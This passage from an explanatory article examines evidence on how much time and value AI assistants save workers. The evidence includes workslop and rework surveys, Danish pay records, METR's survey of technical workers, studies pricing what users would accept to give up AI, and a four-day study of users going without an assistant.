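Glean, which sponsors the institute, sells software that connects assistants to a company's own information, so it benefits from a finding that AI saves a lot of time but wastes much of it because it lacks information. Glean's press release, *Workers Say AI Saves 11 Hours a Week* (2026), advises employers to give AI more of that information, among other things. Academics from several universities co-wrote the report, which acknowledges that its sample has a larger share of senior staff, technology workers and AI users than the wider workforce.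 The figures are a poor guide to how much time an ordinary office worker saves or loses.

### Work passed on to colleagues

An assistant can also save one person's time by using up someone else's. Researchers from Stanford University and the coaching company BetterUp call AI-made work that looks polished but has little substance "workslop". They estimate that 40% of US workers received some in a recent month, according to The Next Web's *AI is saving workers hours a week*. In the Work AI Institute's survey, 41% said they sometimes deliver AI-made work they couldn't explain, and 12% said they hand over output they believe is wrong.

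Suppose a manager saves an hour by having an AI assistant turn half a page of notes into a six-page briefing. Four colleagues then each spend an extra 20 minutes trying to find the point, 80 minutes in total, so the team loses 20 minutes overall. The usual survey question would record only the manager's hour, because it doesn't cover time people lose through someone else's use of AI.

It is unclear how much time people lose this way. In the table above, cleaning up and switching between tools together take only 12 minutes a week, which suggests that most people spend far more time correcting their own assistant's output than dealing with output from a colleague's. But people may not recognise AI-made work when they receive it, or may count the time they spend on it as ordinary editing.

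The Next Web also describes a survey of 3,200 business leaders by the software company Workday. It found that 85% of employees save one to seven hours a week but lose nearly 40% of that time to rework. If the leaders were answering for their staff, they were estimating other people's time savings and rework.

### Pay and hours in Denmark

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, compared what workers reported with what they earned. In late 2024 they surveyed about 25,000 Danes in 11 occupations that suit AI, including teachers, office clerks, accountants and journalists. Denmark's statistics office linked the answers to official monthly records of pay and hours. The March 2026 paper updates a study first circulated as *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*.

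People who had used a chatbot for work reported saving an average of 3.0% of their hours, or 72 minutes in a 40-hour week. Averages by occupation ranged from 0.7% for teachers to 6.1% for marketing professionals. The 3.0% average includes people who had used a chatbot only a few times, which helps explain why it is lower than the American figure for people who used AI in the past week.

The researchers asked those who saved time what they did with it. People could give more than one answer.

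| Use of the time saved | Share of people |
|---|---|
| Different work tasks | 85% |
| More of the same task | 29% |
| Breaks | 7% |
| Leisure | 6% |

These are shares of people, so they don't show how much of the saved time went to each use. Someone who spent 50 minutes on other tasks and 10 minutes on a coffee break would count in two rows.

Chatbots also created work. About 8% of users whose employers did nothing to promote chatbots had taken on new kinds of tasks because of them, and the share was about twice as high where employers did promote them. About a third of the new AI-related tasks involved checking AI output or making sure people used AI properly. Even among teachers who had never used a chatbot, one in ten had more work because of AI, mostly because their students were using it.

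Humlum and Vestergaard compared how the earnings of users and non-users changed after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Users earned about 9% more than non-users if their employer encouraged chatbot use and 4% more if it did not, but they had already earned more before ChatGPT existed. After the release, users' pay and recorded hours changed by about as much as non-users'. The results rule out an average effect of more than 2% by the end of 2024. Even people who used a chatbot every day, or who said it saved them over an hour on each day of use, saw no detectable change in earnings. Among users, 97.7% said that chatbots had not affected their pay.

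A 2% limit is fairly loose when the reported saving is only 3%. The study would probably have detected a pay rise equal to the whole saving, but it could have missed a rise of 1.5%. Official records of hours may also fail to show small changes in how people spend the day. A clerk who saves 14 minutes a day and spends them chatting to a colleague has gained something that wouldn't appear in the records.

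Humlum and Vestergaard consider several possible reasons why the savings did not lead to higher pay. People may overestimate how much time they save, as the developers in METR's trial did. Employers may be reluctant to reward the use of tools they did not ask for. Workers may also value an easier job enough to accept unchanged pay. Rigid pay rules do not fully explain the result, because the researchers found no effect on pay for software developers, who negotiate individually, or for teachers, whose pay depends on collective agreements.

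Chatbot users were somewhat more likely than non-users to move into a new occupation. Pay grew 12 percentage points faster for those who moved than for other Danish workers. But changing jobs often brings a pay rise anyway, so chatbot use may explain little of the difference. The records end in December 2024, and both the assistants and how people use them have changed a lot since.

### Who decides what to do with the time?

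Employees may have little say in how they use time they save at work. Some employers respond by expecting more output, while others give no direction. In a sample of 8,989 regular AI users, the consultancy BCG (2026) reports that 42% of those without management duties save at least a full working day a week, but that 66% get little or no guidance on what to do with the time. More than half do not put it into strategic work. The share saving at least a day is 52% among managers and 60% among leaders. Consultancies sell advice on reorganising work, so BCG has an interest in describing unplanned time as a problem, though employees who use it to leave work on time might not consider it one.

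People have more choice at home over how they spend the time they save. Augmented Returns' *The largest productivity impact of AI may be happening at home* finds from households' web browsing records that ChatGPT users do more leisure browsing. They may be finishing chores such as holiday bookings or tax forms sooner and relaxing in the time saved. Or ChatGPT may make leisure browsing more enjoyable, in which case they could browse more without having saved any time.

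### Faster work and more valuable work

Even an accurate estimate of time saved can exaggerate how much someone benefits. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, mostly software engineers, researchers and academics. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported increase in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. One question asked how many months respondents would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's. Another asked how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would need to replace them.

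One reason for the gap is that people take on different tasks once AI has made them quick. In a separate note, METR (2026) uses "Cadillac task" for a low-value task that someone does only because AI has made it quick.

Suppose an office manager works 40 hours a week. AI doesn't speed up any of her usual work, but it lets her produce an illustrated staff newsletter, which she had never made before, in 2 hours instead of 20. She now spends 38 hours on her usual work and 2 on the newsletter. The newsletter is worth as much to the office as 3 hours of her usual work.

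| Measure | Calculation | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Speed on the work she did before AI | 40/40 | 0% |
| Value of what she produces | (38 + 3)/40 | 2.5% |
| Speed on the work she does now | (38 + 20)/40 | 45% |

METR shows that, under some simplifying assumptions, the three measures always come in this order:

gain on old tasks ≤ gain in value ≤ gain on new tasks

The main assumption is that people know how much AI helps with each task and choose the tasks that produce the most value. This is not always true. If the newsletter is worth only one hour of the manager's usual work, the value of her output falls by 2.5%, but the gain in speed on her new tasks is still 45%.

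If a national survey asked the manager how many extra hours she would have needed without AI, she could truthfully answer 18, although the office gained only one hour's worth of value. Such cases have a limited effect on survey results because the highest answer option is "more than 4 hours". Surveys can also understate AI's value when it makes work better instead of faster.

METR's figures come from an unusual group of people. Only about 2% of those it emailed responded, and people with strong views about AI may have been more likely to respond. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value, possibly because they knew how badly developers had misjudged their speed in the earlier trial. METR also examined seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. It could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

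### What people would accept to give up AI

Another way to measure the benefit is to ask people to put a price on it. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month, starting the next morning, in return for money. Each person received one offer, chosen at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. They used the share of people who accepted each amount to estimate the smallest payment users would take.

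| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment needed for a month | $98 | $124.50 |
| Median payment needed for a month | $3.40 | $11.40 |
| US users | 99 million | 115 million |
| Total for a year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

The paper also gives the 2025 median as $2.27. The yearly total is the average payment multiplied by the number of users and by 12. It estimates consumer surplus, the benefit people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. Consumers worldwide spent about $14 billion on these tools in 2025, so by this estimate users get far more from the tools than the companies do.

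Estimates of AI's total value to users have grown with each survey. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes an earlier figure of $97 billion for 2024, and Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the total at $183 billion in July 2026. The value per user fell slightly between March and July 2026, so the recent growth came from new users.

The average is about 11 times the median because a few people place a very high value on AI. About 12% of those offered $500 refused it. If we count 12% of all respondents at $500, they contribute $60 to the average, nearly half of it. But only about one in seven of the 1,908 people in the March survey, roughly 270, received the $500 offer, so this part of the estimate depends on about 30 people's answers. The true average could also be higher, since some of them might have refused $1,000.

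Frequent users valued AI most, and people who used it for work valued it more than those who did not. Using AI for writing made no clear difference to how much people valued it after adjusting for other uses, although many people report saving time on writing.

A rough comparison with the time surveys suggests that people do not value a saved hour very highly. US users report saving 2.2 hours a week at work, or about 9.5 hours a month. Dividing $124.50 by 9.5 gives about $13 an hour, which is well below the average American wage and also includes the value people get from AI outside work. The comparison is loose because only about half of the people in the pricing survey used AI for work. A low value would make sense if most of the saved time goes to the employer, as in Denmark.

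These answers are weak evidence because the choice was hypothetical, so nobody actually had to forgo $50 or spend a month without an assistant. Allu and Kagan's search experiment avoided this problem by offering real prizes. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that any such bias probably affects all their surveys, so the trend is more informative than the level. People may also forget to count AI built into search engines and other services.

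People can give odd answers to hypothetical questions. In METR's survey, the median technical worker said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month, and some offered more than their entire estimated pay. METR did not know what respondents earned, so it had a language model estimate their pay from their employer and location. METR considers the evidence weak and suggests that a future study actually take AI away from some participants for a month.

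### Four days without an assistant

*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied ten frequent users in South Korea who went without AI for only four working days. All but one were in their twenties. Six were students, and the others were a DJ, a content creator, a junior software developer and a private English teacher. Participants wrote in a diary whenever they felt the urge to use an assistant, and the researchers interviewed them afterwards.

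Several participants missed being able to ask a question without bothering anybody. One avoided asking other people for fear of seeming like a "finger prince", Korean slang for someone who asks about things they could easily look up. Participants found searching the web hard work because they had to think of keywords and try different ones. Some put tasks off until the study was over. The English teacher became nervous about how long it took to find materials, and had to rearrange her schedule or work late.

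Participants often underestimated how long work would take without an assistant, so some heavy users may save more time than they realise. METR's developers made the opposite mistake. However, some of the time participants lost during their four days without AI may reflect dependence on the assistant. All ten said that using assistants had held back their skills, and someone who is out of practice at searching or writing will be slower than if they had never had an assistant.

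They also lowered their standards. One graduate student normally had ChatGPT correct her English messages to her professor, but without AI during the study, she decided they didn't have to be perfect and skipped the corrections. If she told a survey how long it would take her to correct every message by hand, she would be counting hours she would never have spent.

Participants were glad that when they had to follow the reasoning themselves, they again understood their work better and felt the results were more their own. Two found that other people helped them more than an assistant did.

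The study had only ten participants and deliberately recruited people who depended on assistants. All ten accepted a real payment of about $48 for going without AI, keeping the diary and giving an interview. People who would have lost more by going without AI may have chosen not to take part. One student said she would not have taken part if she had had a coding assignment that week.

With less time available, participants also had to decide which tasks mattered most, and some realised they had been handing work central to their profession over to AI. That did not always make them want to do more of it themselves. The graduate student who had stopped polishing her messages concluded that she was a researcher, not a developer, and that learning to code without AI was not worth her time.
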